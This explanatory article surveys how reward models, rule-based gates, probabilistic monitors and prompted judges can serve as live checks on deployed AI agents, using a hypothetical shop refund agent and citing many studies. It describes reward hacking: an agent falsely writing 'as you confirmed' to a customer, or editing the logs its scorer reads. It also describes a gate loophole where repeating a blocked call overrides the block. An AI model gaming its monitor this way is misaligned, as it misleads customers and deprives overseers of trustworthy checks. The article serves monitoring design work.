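# Reward Models as Continuous Checks on Deployed AI Agents

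## What reward models are and why they might be used after release

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to the output of another AI system. To build one, developers have people compare two outputs and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred output the higher score. Companies usually use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. They adjust the language model until its answers score well, and normally leave the reward model out of the finished product.

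A reward model could also be deployed with the product as a continuous check. It can score a system's behaviour while the system is working, and a bad score can trigger a response, such as blocking an action or alerting a member of staff. This is most useful for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools and acting on other systems. An agent may do something harmful, such as transferring money by mistake, before anyone reviews it, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer.

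### How comparisons become a score

Suppose a person sees two replies to the same request, A and B. The reward model assigns each a number, r(A) and r(B), and the gap between the numbers fixes the predicted probability that the person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the person has a 50% chance of choosing A. If A scores 1.1 points higher, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33 and 1/1.33 is about 0.75, so the chance is 75%. Doubling the gap to 2.2 raises it to 90%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference in Elo points used to estimate the chance that one player beats the other.

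Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small final layer to an existing language model, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number, the score. For each recorded comparison, training calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person made. If A scores 1.1 higher than B, the penalty is about 0.29 if the person chose A and about 1.39 if the person chose B. The penalty is largest when the model gave a high probability to the choice the person rejected. Training shifts the scores to reduce the average penalty.

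The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score. Training procedures can rescale the scores, but a check on a live agent often has only one output to score, which is one reason thresholds are hard to set. The scores also predict which of two outputs people would choose after seeing both. If the people who made the comparisons could not detect a certain fault, the reward model would not learn from their data to penalize it.

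### Numbers, critiques and prompted judges

The reward model just described outputs only a number. *Generative* reward models write a critique before giving a verdict or a score. A judge, often called "LLM-as-a-judge", is a general language model that assesses outputs by following written instructions, without special training for the task. *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on critique-writing reward models, treats these as three separate categories, while Lambert groups judges with generative reward models. The categories overlap for a historical reason. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), prompted judges came first, and researchers then began to train models for the same task, at first on examples and later by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens the behavior that gets rewarded.

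Critiques answer a real complaint. A single number, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects, is opaque, and a member of staff who receives an alert will want to know what went wrong. But the written reason may have had little to do with the verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a model to list criteria, compare two responses on each, and then name a winner. When they rewarded it only for naming the right winner, its accuracy on winners rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, while its accuracy on the separate criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%. It had become better at picking and worse at explaining. Rewarding sound criterion-level verdicts as well, and guiding the choice of criteria, brought that second figure up to 65.75%, which still leaves about a third of the stated reasons wrong. (Another language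 model had turned the human feedback into the reference answers, so these figures carry some error of their own.)

No single type of scorer is best on every test. Lambert reports that generative models tend to trail ordinary reward models on the standard tests. The same pattern appears in Chen and colleagues' comparison on RewardBench, the older test, where the best number-only model scored 93.8% and their own critique-writing model scored 87.2%. But on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a scorer, their model scored 75.7% and the best number-only model scored 68.3%. Chen and colleagues were evaluating their own model, and the prompted judges in their table date from 2024.

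Here, "scorer" covers all of these and two simpler devices, fixed rules and activation probes. Activation probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. Findings about one kind of scorer don't automatically apply to another. For example, a developer can rewrite a judge's instructions in an afternoon, but correcting a reward model usually takes new comparisons.

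### An agent that issues refunds

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test for customer-service agents that serves as a running example here. Its retail half has a written policy, a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. The software enforces some of the rules. For example, the tool returns an error if the agent names a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. Other rules exist only in the policy, and following them is up to the agent.

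A shop might give an agent like this the power to issue refunds. Suppose a customer wants to return a water bottle that cost $54. The agent looks up the order, sees that the bottle has arrived, states the amount and asks the customer to confirm. When the customer says yes, the agent calls the refund tool and reports that the money is on its way. The full record of the run is called a *trajectory*. It runs from the agent's instructions to its last reply and includes its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. A second trajectory might be identical except that the agent never asks for confirmation, which the shop's policy requires.

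Both runs leave the same entries in the database. The automatic scoring in τ-bench compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent's replies contain the required information, so both runs could earn full marks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a return made without the customer's explicit confirmation. A person who compared the two runs would probably prefer the first, and a reward model trained on many such choices might learn to score it higher.

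But a single score for the whole trajectory would arrive after the refund. Process reward models, which researchers developed for step-by-step reasoning, score each step as it happens. Such a model would score the refund agent's failure to ask the question before the tool call goes through, provided that someone has labelled enough individual steps to train it.

### From video clips to working agents

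The modern method began with games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write down a scoring rule. They showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. People found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give consistent absolute scores. The agent kept practising against the current reward model while the researchers kept refitting that model to the latest answers. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. To allow for careless answers, the researchers assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, so no predicted preference can exceed 95%.

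In one of their side experiments, they gathered comparisons only at the beginning and left the reward model unchanged while the agent went on learning. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. The early comparisons had captured only part of what makes good play, and the agent had reached situations they did not cover. A reward model that runs beside a released agent is in a similar position unless someone keeps collecting comparisons, though an agent that is no longer training against the score has less opportunity to find gaps in the reward model.

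*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) then proposed the method for agents in general, including ones that might write software or run a business. The proposal assumes that a model can learn what users want accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption also makes a continuous check appealing. A scorer for the refund agent has to recognise a bad refund, which may take less skill than handling the customer.

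They also described two main ways a score can fail. *Reward hacking* means obtaining a high score without doing what the designers wanted to measure. An agent can do this by exploiting mistakes in the scoring: a refund agent might write "as you confirmed" to a customer who confirmed nothing, because trajectories with that phrase score well. It can also interfere with the scoring itself, for example by editing the log that the scorer reads. The other failure, *distributional shift*, arises because machine-learning models are usually reliable only on inputs like their training data. *Drift* is a broader term for any change after release in the agent, its tasks, people's preferences or the scorer that alters what a score means. For example, if the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, a reward model fitted to last year's comparisons will still give high scores to refunds on day 20.

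Leike and colleagues discussed five ways to establish trust in an agent trained this way: careful design, testing, interpretability (methods for understanding a model's inner workings), formal verification and theoretical guarantees. They did not include running the reward model on the agent after release. Their closest proposal, elsewhere in the paper, was to use the same techniques to train a model that blocks unacceptable actions. They suggested blocking these actions because an agent can make up for a penalty with later rewards but cannot use those rewards to get past a block.

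In their tests on nine Atari games, the learned reward followed the true game score closely in some, such as Beamrider, and poorly in others, such as Breakout. The researchers could see the difference because the games have built-in scores. A refund conversation has no such score, so a similar mismatch could go unnoticed.

### Training signal, test and check

A shop could use the same reward model to train the refund agent, test it before release, and check it in operation. In training, the scores change the agent. In the test, developers run the agent on a prepared set of requests and use the scores to decide whether it is ready. In operation, each score concerns one real conversation and affects what happens in it. A single wrong score matters little in training, where it is one among many thousands, or in a test, where it shifts an average slightly. In operation, it holds up a customer's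 legitimate refund or lets a bad one through.

*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) defines monitoring as supervision that prevents unintended actions without feeding anything back into the model. In practice, operators can easily cross that boundary. If they let an agent retry until a draft passes, or retrain it every month on its best-scoring conversations, the check creates optimisation pressure towards behaviour that scores well, whether or not the behaviour is good. This recreates the conditions for reward hacking.

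The argument for checking agents in operation is that tests are weak. Language models play the customers in τ-bench, and *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with real people on 18 of the retail tasks. On tasks that the agent had completed in three out of five attempts with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with participants in the United States. On tasks where it had failed all five attempts, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. Part of the gap between 0% and 30.8% is probably chance, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail five times in a row in about one case out of three. The agent was also GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. The results also depended on which model played the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when a later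 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet replaced an earlier one in that role.

Test sets also contain mistakes. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the original benchmark still includes tasks that are impossible or have no single right outcome, even after revisions. Better tests would fix only some of these problems. No fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges after trouble with a model in internal use.

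That is a good reason to monitor agents at work, but a weaker reason to use a reward model to do it. A reward model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons, and human raters may never have judged the kind of conversation that test designers failed to foresee. Before the shop relies on the score, it needs to know whether the score is trustworthy, including when something pushes the agent towards higher scores, and whether it stays trustworthy as the agent, the customers and the refund policy change. The shop also needs a way to check this without a true score for comparison.

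## How a scorer is built into a working agent

Where the shop puts the scorer partly determines how far it can rely on the scores. The same reward model could read each refund request before the shop pays, or read the day's conversations overnight, and its mistakes would have different consequences. Whoever builds the check has to decide what the scorer rates, when it runs, what information it receives and what happens after a bad score.

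### What to score, and when

The smallest thing to score is a single action, such as one call to the refund tool. Scoring each call lets the shop step in before the money moves, but many faults don't show in one call. A $54 refund for a water bottle looks the same whether or not the customer agreed to it. A step score also considers what led up to the action, and a trajectory score covers the whole run. An operator can also compare agents across a fleet. If forty copies of the refund agent each send money to the same bank card, every conversation may look fine by itself, and only a comparison will expose the fraud.

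Step scores need a careful definition. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process reward models that estimate whether a step is correct in itself from those that estimate how much it contributes to a good final result. These estimates can differ for the refund agent. Skipping the confirmation question breaks the shop's policy, but it hardly changes the chance of a happy customer, since most people who ask for a refund want one. A shop that cares about its policy therefore has to tell its labellers to judge whether each step is correct in itself.

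A check that runs before the action can prevent a loss, but every customer has to wait for it. A check after each turn can run while the customer is reading or typing, and still leaves time to correct a wrong promise. After the session, the scorer has the complete record and can process thousands of conversations together, but by then the shop can only repair the damage. CSIRO's *Continuous RAI Validator*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency for checking AI systems in operation, lets the operator configure when and how often checks run. A shop might check every refund but only a sample of questions about delivery.

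The scorer's input limits what it can catch. The customer's "yes" is in the chat, so a scorer that receives only the tool calls can't tell a confirmed refund from an unconfirmed one. If it receives only the agent's last message, it can't check the phrase "as you confirmed" against the chat. The shop could add the customer's messages, the database results, the agent's chain of thought or even its internal activity. Each addition takes computing time, and some add risks. For example, a customer can write "your supervisor has approved this" to try to sway the scorer as well as the agent.

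The mildest response to a bad score is to log it. The shop can also alert a member of staff, ask the customer, pause the run, block the action or have the agent choose a different one. The right response depends on how much harm a false alarm would do and whether anyone can undo the action. If a confirmation is missing, the software can show the customer a button labelled "Refund $54" to get it, which wastes a few seconds if the alarm was false. Suspected fraud calls for a pause and a member of staff, because asking the customer suspected of it would achieve little.

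### AgentLTL: one set of rules for three jobs

A check can work without a learned scorer. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for writing rules about an agent's tool calls. The language builds on linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The shop could write a rule that no refund may happen until a confirmation has happened, or that an email receipt must eventually follow every refund.

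Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

Suppose the shop has four rules. Before issuing a refund, the agent must look up the order (weight 3) and get confirmation (weight 4). It must refund the amount in the order (weight 2) and use the payment method on file (weight 1). A run that skips only the confirmation scores 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

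The simplest use of the rules is to grade finished runs, but they can also serve as a gate during a run. Before each tool call, the software adds the proposed call to the record so far and checks whether it breaks any rule beyond repair. An unconfirmed refund does, because the confirmation had to come first. AgentLTL checks for a missing receipt only when the run ends, because the agent may still send one before then. If the rule required a receipt within three calls, the software could detect the breach once three calls had passed. The gate checks each rule separately and ignores the overall score, which is sensible because an average would let good conduct elsewhere offset a serious breach.

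When AgentLTL detects a breach, it can log it and carry on, block the call with a warning, block the call and end the run after repeated breaches, or stop the run at once. Elkoussy and Perez tested the two middle options on seven models, with 360 runs per model in each setting. The tasks used artificial arithmetic tools so that software could work out the right procedure and answer. Blocking with a warning raised average compliance for five of the seven models, with the largest gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 0.596 to 0.867. The share of correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average.

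Ending the run after three breaches of the same rule did worse. Three models complied less than they had without supervision, including Kimi-K2.6, which fell from 0.831 to 0.724. Elkoussy and Perez explain that an agent whose run has ended can't recover from its mistake. Compliance also fell partly because a run cut short automatically fails every rule that requires a later call. They also warn that stopping halfway through a transaction can itself do harm, which matters more for a real shop. If the agent has cancelled an order as part of an exchange and the gate then blocks the replacement, the customer has neither item.

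The warning setting also has a loophole. If the agent immediately repeats the blocked call with identical arguments, the software treats the repeat as a deliberate override and allows the call. Agents rarely did this in the tests, but a shop would want to close the loophole for refunds.

The same score can train the agent. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short tasks. Compliance made up half of the reward, and the rest came from correct answers and similarity to a known good run. On two kinds of task left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803. Each answer was a whole number that could be checked exactly, so the agent can't have improved only at satisfying the rules, but most refund conversations have no answer that can be checked this way.

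Elkoussy and Perez consider it an advantage to use one set of rules for evaluation, operation and training, because the three can't become inconsistent. But a gap in the rules then appears in all three, so if training teaches the agent to exploit the gap, the gate won't catch the exploit.

### ProbGuard: estimating whether a run will stay safe

AgentLTL's gate acts when a rule is about to break. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to act earlier by estimating the chance of a breach later in the run. The system learns its scorer from records of what agents did, without human preferences.

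Experts first choose a few yes-or-no facts that bear on safety. For a household robot these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is a *state*. The software then counts, in recorded runs, how often the agent moved from each state to each of the others. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. To avoid treating a move as impossible just because it is missing from the records, the software adds 1 to the count of every permitted move:

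P(next state) = (recorded moves to that state + 1) / (all recorded moves from the present state + number of permitted moves)

It uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the run will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that chance is below a threshold.

A hypothetical chain for the refund agent is built from records in which the agent stated the amount and waited for an answer 40 times. The customer confirmed 30 times, the conversation ended without a refund 6 times, and the agent refunded without confirmation 4 times. After adding one to each count, the estimated chance of an unconfirmed refund is (4 + 1)/(40 + 3), or about 12%. If the other two outcomes are safe, the chance of staying safe is about 88%, which triggers an intervention at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.7.

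The 0.9 threshold would trigger an intervention in every conversation that reached this state, including the roughly nine in ten that would have gone well. The chain contains no information about the particular customer or the agent's next action. A reward model that took the conversation as input might distinguish the good cases from the bad, though its reasoning would be harder to inspect.

Wang and colleagues found many false alarms of this sort when they tried ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model. It warned before the violation in all seven test scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, there were no false alarms on safe drives, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead. At 0.7, some warnings came much earlier, up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate was 100%. At 0.5, the rate was 75%.

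ProbGuard was also tested on a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o-mini. When the predicted chance of staying safe fell below the threshold, ProbGuard either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt that gave the rule at risk and the evidence for the prediction.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
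| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 prevents nearly all the unsafe runs, but it also prevents most of the useful work. Warning the agent at 0.9 leads to fewer unsafe runs and more useful work than stopping it at 0.5, so the choice of response can matter as much as the choice of threshold. However, the agent can ignore the warning, and about one run in seven was still unsafe.

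The estimates are rough. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, but they calculated that they needed at least 185 to get within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence. With so few runs, the difference between 0.88 and a threshold of 0.9 means very little. They also don't update the chain once the agent is in use, so a new version of the agent could behave quite differently from the one in the records.

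### Scoring several actions and taking the best

An ordinary reward model's scores are meaningful only relative to each other, which makes it hard to set a threshold. The agent can instead propose several next actions and carry out the one the reward model scores highest.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, built such a system for agents that make long series of tool calls. They had found that agents left alone preferred a tool with a lower success rate than an alternative at 49% of the decision points they examined. Undoing steps afterwards seldom helped, since 95% of failed runs were still unrecoverable after undoing one step, and 76% after undoing four.

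The scorer gives each proposed call a value, which is the estimated chance that the task will succeed if the agent makes that call, and a confidence in that estimate. The agent makes the call for which value times confidence is highest. For example, it would choose a call with value 0.6 and confidence 0.9, which gets 0.54, over one with value 0.9 and confidence 0.5, which gets 0.45.

Ordinary records rarely contain comparisons because they show only the call the agent made. Li and colleagues drew theirs from matching situations in past runs, a simulator, and a language model that predicted how each option would turn out. They used no human preferences, although a preference-trained reward model could do the same job.

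Across three benchmarks and two small language models, the full system completed an average of 49.70% of tasks, as judged by GPT-4o. When the researchers removed the scorer's guidance from the runs they used for training, the average fell to 43.68%. Because this comparison only concerns guidance during training, it doesn't show how much the scorer would add to a finished agent.

The design has gaps as a safety check. The agent carries out the best proposal even if all of them are bad, unless the designer also sets a minimum score, which reintroduces the threshold problem. A score for finishing the task may also favour the wrong action, such as skipping the confirmation question, because asking it gives the customer another chance to leave before the task is finished. A preference score could penalise skipping the question if people had compared such cases. Choosing the top-scoring proposal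 also tends to favour actions that the scorer has overrated, increasingly so as the number of proposals grows.

### What rules and learned scores each do better

Rules are better where the policy is exact. The shop can change its return period by editing one number, whereas a reward model would need new comparisons. A rule also gives the same result on the same record every time, and staff can see why it blocked a refund.

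But a badly written rule produces wrong verdicts just as reliably. The rules in Elkoussy and Perez's tests came from a single correct run of each task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94.4% of the time but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that models took shortcuts, such as making calls simultaneously when they should have made them in sequence. Some breaches may also have been reasonable alternatives that the rules didn't allow.

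A learned score can cover qualities that are hard to define exactly. A customer who types "fine, whatever" may or may not have agreed to a refund. An agent can also follow every rule while being rude or steering the customer towards store credit. CSIRO lists this kind of problem as the drawback of its own pattern, because the validator has difficulty with risks that are hard to quantify. People who compare two conversations can notice such things without first defining them, and a reward model can learn from their choices, though it may also learn to give higher scores for a pleasant tone.

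Rules and learned judgements can disagree even on a question that sounds simple, such as whether an agent's record supports its answer. Elkoussy and Perez also asked agents questions about software projects and applied a rule that every file name, identifier and number in an answer must have appeared in the results of a tool call. They then had a language model judge whether the record supported each answer. The rule passed 20.9% of the answers and the judge passed 6.4%. The two agreed on 77.6% of answers, but mostly because both rejected most of them. These percentages imply that only about 2.5% of answers passed both, so most of the answers that the judge accepted had failed the rule. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that passing the rule was necessary but not sufficient for the judge to accept an answer.

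Some answers satisfied the rule only because they were refusals and contained nothing to check. Similarly, a refund agent that never gives a refund will never break a rule about refunds.

The two methods can work together. AgentLTL lets users include their own yes-or-no functions in a rule, so a shop could have a language model decide whether the customer has confirmed and leave the rest to the rule. Staff could then test that one judgement separately. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) recommends a similar division for autonomous systems, in which language models predict what is likely to happen and fill in missing information, while formal rules handle enforcement and take over when the predictions are unreliable. The paper presents this as a vision and contains no experiments. A preference score might fit best after the rules, where it could rank the conversations that passed and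 send the worst to staff.

### How long a check takes

A check can take anywhere from microseconds to hundreds of milliseconds. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) describes a gate that decides whether an agent should run a *skill*, a packaged way of doing some task. Each decision takes about 75 microseconds, excluding some processing of the request and the skill that the system does in advance. The run that follows takes a minute or more. ProbGuard takes about 430 milliseconds to calculate a probability from scratch, but under 50 milliseconds if it has already worked out the answer for each state. In the driving tests, it took about 100 milliseconds.

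A prompted judge is slower. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports 1.2 seconds per judgement, or 2.4 seconds for an average run with two actions to check. To save time, the system first applies fixed checks and a small learned classifier, which together take less than 10 milliseconds per run. It sends only 3.1% of decisions to the judge, which brings the average down to 0.073 seconds per run. Customers whose cases go to the judge still have to wait, and an action that the faster checks wrongly approve never reaches the judge.

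An ordinary reward model can score a finished conversation in one pass, but a step-by-step gate may have to reread the conversation from the beginning each time. Suppose a run has 40 steps of 300 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Scoring it once at the end requires processing 12,000 tokens. Scoring it from the beginning after every step requires processing 300, then 600 and so on, for a total of 246,000. A system can avoid most of this repetition by storing its earlier calculations, but this uses more memory. Reward models that write critiques usually take longer still, and Liu and colleagues suggest small scorers or a series of checks like Agent-Sentry's for systems that handle many requests.

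### The refund agent's full loop

Suppose the shop uses rules to check each refund before it happens and a reward model to score each conversation after it closes. The agent refunds a water bottle without asking, because a rule wrongly counted the customer's "OK, so how does this work?" as a confirmation. The software records the whole trajectory, taking the tool calls from the shop's own systems, and the reward model scores it −1.3.

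The shop should log that number with the versions of the agent, the reward model, the rules and the threshold in use at the time. Otherwise, if alerts double next month, nobody will be able to tell whether the agent got worse or the scorer changed. Keeping the scores of conversations that raised no alarm is also useful, since a gradual shift in all of them may be the earliest sign of drift. Someone should also read the cases where the rules and the reward model disagree, as they do here.

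To set the threshold, the shop can take several hundred conversations that staff have already reviewed, sort them by score and find the score below which enough are bad to justify having someone review them. If that score is −1, the water-bottle conversation falls below it and goes to a reviewer, who finds that the customer never agreed and writes to her.

The reviewer's verdict is also a new training label, but the usual training method needs a choice between two conversations, and the verdict covers only one. The shop can pair this run with a similar one in which the agent did ask, or it can train a different kind of reward model directly on good-or-bad labels. Liu and colleagues describe the second approach as common when each run has a right-or-wrong outcome. This kind of model gives a probability between 0 and 1, which makes a threshold easier to interpret if the probabilities are accurate.

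If staff review only the conversations that scored badly, the faults the reward model misses will never get into its training data, so the shop should also send staff a random sample of the rest. Nobody finds out how blocked refunds would have turned out, so those outcomes are missing from the data too.

When the shop retrains the reward model, it must also reset the threshold. The new model may rank conversations in the same order as the old one but score each of them two points higher. A threshold of −1 would then let through conversations that used to raise an alarm. The model needs upkeep for as long as the check runs, and Liu and colleagues list serving, monitoring and updating the model, and refreshing its data, as continuing costs.

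So far only the scorer has changed, but its scores can also affect the agent. The agent may retry after a warning, it may be retrained using the scores, or staff may rewrite its instructions to reduce the number of alerts.

Scores can change the service even when nobody changes the agent. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a system that chooses which language model should handle each request. It learns from a reward equal to a quality score, which may come from a judge or from users, minus 0.4 times the cost, 0.3 times the delay and a penalty for technical failures. Cost and delay are each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with quality 0.8 and cost and delay of 0.5 earns 0.45. A cheaper, faster model with quality 0.7 and cost and delay of 0.1 earns 0.63, so the reward favors it. If the judge overrates the cheaper model's polite but careless answers, more and more customers will get them.

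All these routes create optimisation pressure. The shop can partly protect itself by keeping a second scorer, or a regular human review, whose results it never uses to train, select or correct the agent.

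## What theory predicts about a score used as a check

The refund shop can work out some limits of its check before it collects any data, because they follow from the mathematics of scoring. The limit on thresholds applies to reward models trained on comparisons. The limits on choosing by score and finding rare faults apply to any scorer, including a judge or a probe.

### Why one threshold may not suit every task

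A constant added to every score leaves a reward model's predictions unchanged, and so does a number that differs from task to task, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training language models directly from comparisons, proves. Let r(x, A) be the score of run A on task x, and let f(x) be any quantity that depends only on the task. For two runs of the same task,

(r(x, A) + f(x)) − (r(x, B) + f(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

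The predicted preference therefore stays the same. The proof also covers rankings of three or more outputs, so asking people to rank five runs of one task wouldn't help.

Suppose one customer returns an unopened water bottle and another wants a refund for a blender that arrived broken. In each case, people compared a run in which the agent asked for confirmation with a run in which it didn't. Two reward models might give these scores:

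| Run | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle, confirmed | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bottle, not confirmed | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Blender, confirmed | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Blender, not confirmed | −1.6 | 0.9 |

Both models score every confirmed run 1.1 higher than its partner, so both predict that people will prefer it 75% of the time, and they fit the comparisons equally well. A threshold of 1.5 separates the good runs from the bad ones under Model 2, but no threshold does under Model 1, because it scores the unconfirmed bottle refund at least as high as the confirmed blender refund.

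The proof shows what the comparisons leave undetermined, without establishing how a particular reward model will behave. A reward model uses the same weights for every task, which may keep its scores for similar requests roughly comparable. But its training doesn't reward it for this, and developers have little reason to notice when the scores aren't comparable. *Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that two reward models that differ only by a shift f(x) lead to the same best agent in the usual kind of training, but the shift starts to matter when someone sets a threshold on the score.

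Comparisons between tasks would expose the difference between their shifts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both outputs to answer the same prompt. If people compare a bottle run with a blender run, their choices depend on that difference. The paper also argues that such comparisons can give more consistent labels, since outputs for different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In the shop, though, people might prefer the bottle conversation just because the case was easier. Even a single scale for all tasks wouldn't show where acceptable behaviour begins.

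### Giving the score a fixed meaning

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a safety gate needs an extra step to turn a Bradley–Terry score into a probability. The shop could instead collect data that give the score a fixed meaning from the start.

The most direct way is to train on good-or-bad labels instead of comparisons, but the score's meaning then depends on what the labels cover. In the *outcome reward models* that Lambert describes, the labels cover only the final result, so bad reasoning that reaches a right answer counts as right. If the shop labelled runs this way, an agent that skipped the confirmation and paid the correct amount would get a good label.

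Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, keep the comparisons but let people reject every candidate. They give the option of rejecting everything a score of 0, so that the probability of choosing candidate i from J candidates is

P(choose i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + exp(R_1) + … + exp(R_J))

If two drafts score 1 and 0, people choose the better draft 58% of the time, the other 21%, and neither 21%. A positive score means that people would accept the draft more often than they would reject it. People may be stricter about some tasks than others, but the score measures each draft against the standard for its own task, so a threshold of 0 means the same thing for every task. The formula assumes that random variation in people's judgements is independent across options, which is doubtful if two drafts are nearly identical.

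In Rho and Lee's experiments, picking the top-scoring candidate without a threshold let through more than twice as many unacceptable responses with 32 candidates as with one. Withholding responses that scored below a calibrated threshold cut these failures by 70%.

Rho and Lee's method scores runs too low if a team whose bad runs are rare overrepresents them in its training data. Suppose people see one run at a time and reject 10% of them, and the team then builds a training set in which half the runs are rejections. By Rho and Lee's formula, this shifts every score by log(0.5/0.9) − log(0.5/0.1), or about −2.2. A run that should score 2, which people would accept 88% of the time, now scores −0.2 and fails. The team should keep the original proportions, or at least record how it changed them so that it can undo the shift.

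Another remedy is to compare each run with other runs of the same task. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a response's *calibrated reward* as the share of a reference model's responses to the same prompt that it outscores, with ties counting as half. If a bottle refund outscores 80 of 100 reference runs, its calibrated reward is 0.8. Any shift f(x) changes all 101 scores by the same amount, so the calibrated reward stays the same.

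Balashankar and colleagues use this reward for training and report that it reduces reward hacking. Used as a check, it would compare each run only with the reference model's runs on the same task. A threshold of 0.05 would flag about 5% of the reference model's own runs on every task, even tasks it always handles well, and would pass the other 95% even on tasks it always handles badly. The shop could avoid this by comparing each run with one approved run of the same task. If the two score the same, the predicted chance that people prefer the new run is 50%. But staff would have to write and maintain the approved runs, and a new kind of request wouldn't have one.

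The shop can also keep its reward model and use sessions that staff have labelled to convert scores into probabilities. A common choice is the curve

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·r + b)))

where r is the score and the labelled sessions determine a and b. Sorting several hundred reviewed conversations by score to find a threshold is a rough version of this. A single curve can't correct a shift that differs between tasks, however. With Model 1's scores, the probabilities could be right on average but too high for bottles and too low for blenders. The shop would need a curve for each kind of request, and enough labelled bad sessions to fit each one.

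### Choosing the run with the best score

The highest-scoring of several candidates is usually worse than its score suggests, and a simple model gives the size of the gap. In this model, the score equals true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a quality of 0 is average.

The variance of the score is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the best score among 100 candidates averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Quality and error have the same variance, so on average each accounts for half of that score, and that candidate's true quality is about 1.8.

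Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When quality and error both average 0,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

A more accurate scorer leaves a smaller gap between score and true quality. If the variance of the error were a quarter as large, the best of 100 would score about 2.8 and have a true quality of about 2.2.

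| Candidates | Average best score | Average true quality of the winner | Limit on the change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.9 |

The gap between score and quality widens, but quality keeps improving. Under these assumptions, choosing by score is worthwhile as long as nobody takes the winning score at face value. Low scores shouldn't be taken at face value either. The lowest-scoring of 100 sessions scores about −3.5 on average but has a true quality of about −1.8, so the scores will overstate the faults in the lowest-ranked sessions even if the monitor changes nothing.

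The last column gives an upper limit on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much selection changes the agent's behaviour. The divergence is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability with selection divided by its probability without selection. For the best of n candidates, the limit is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms.

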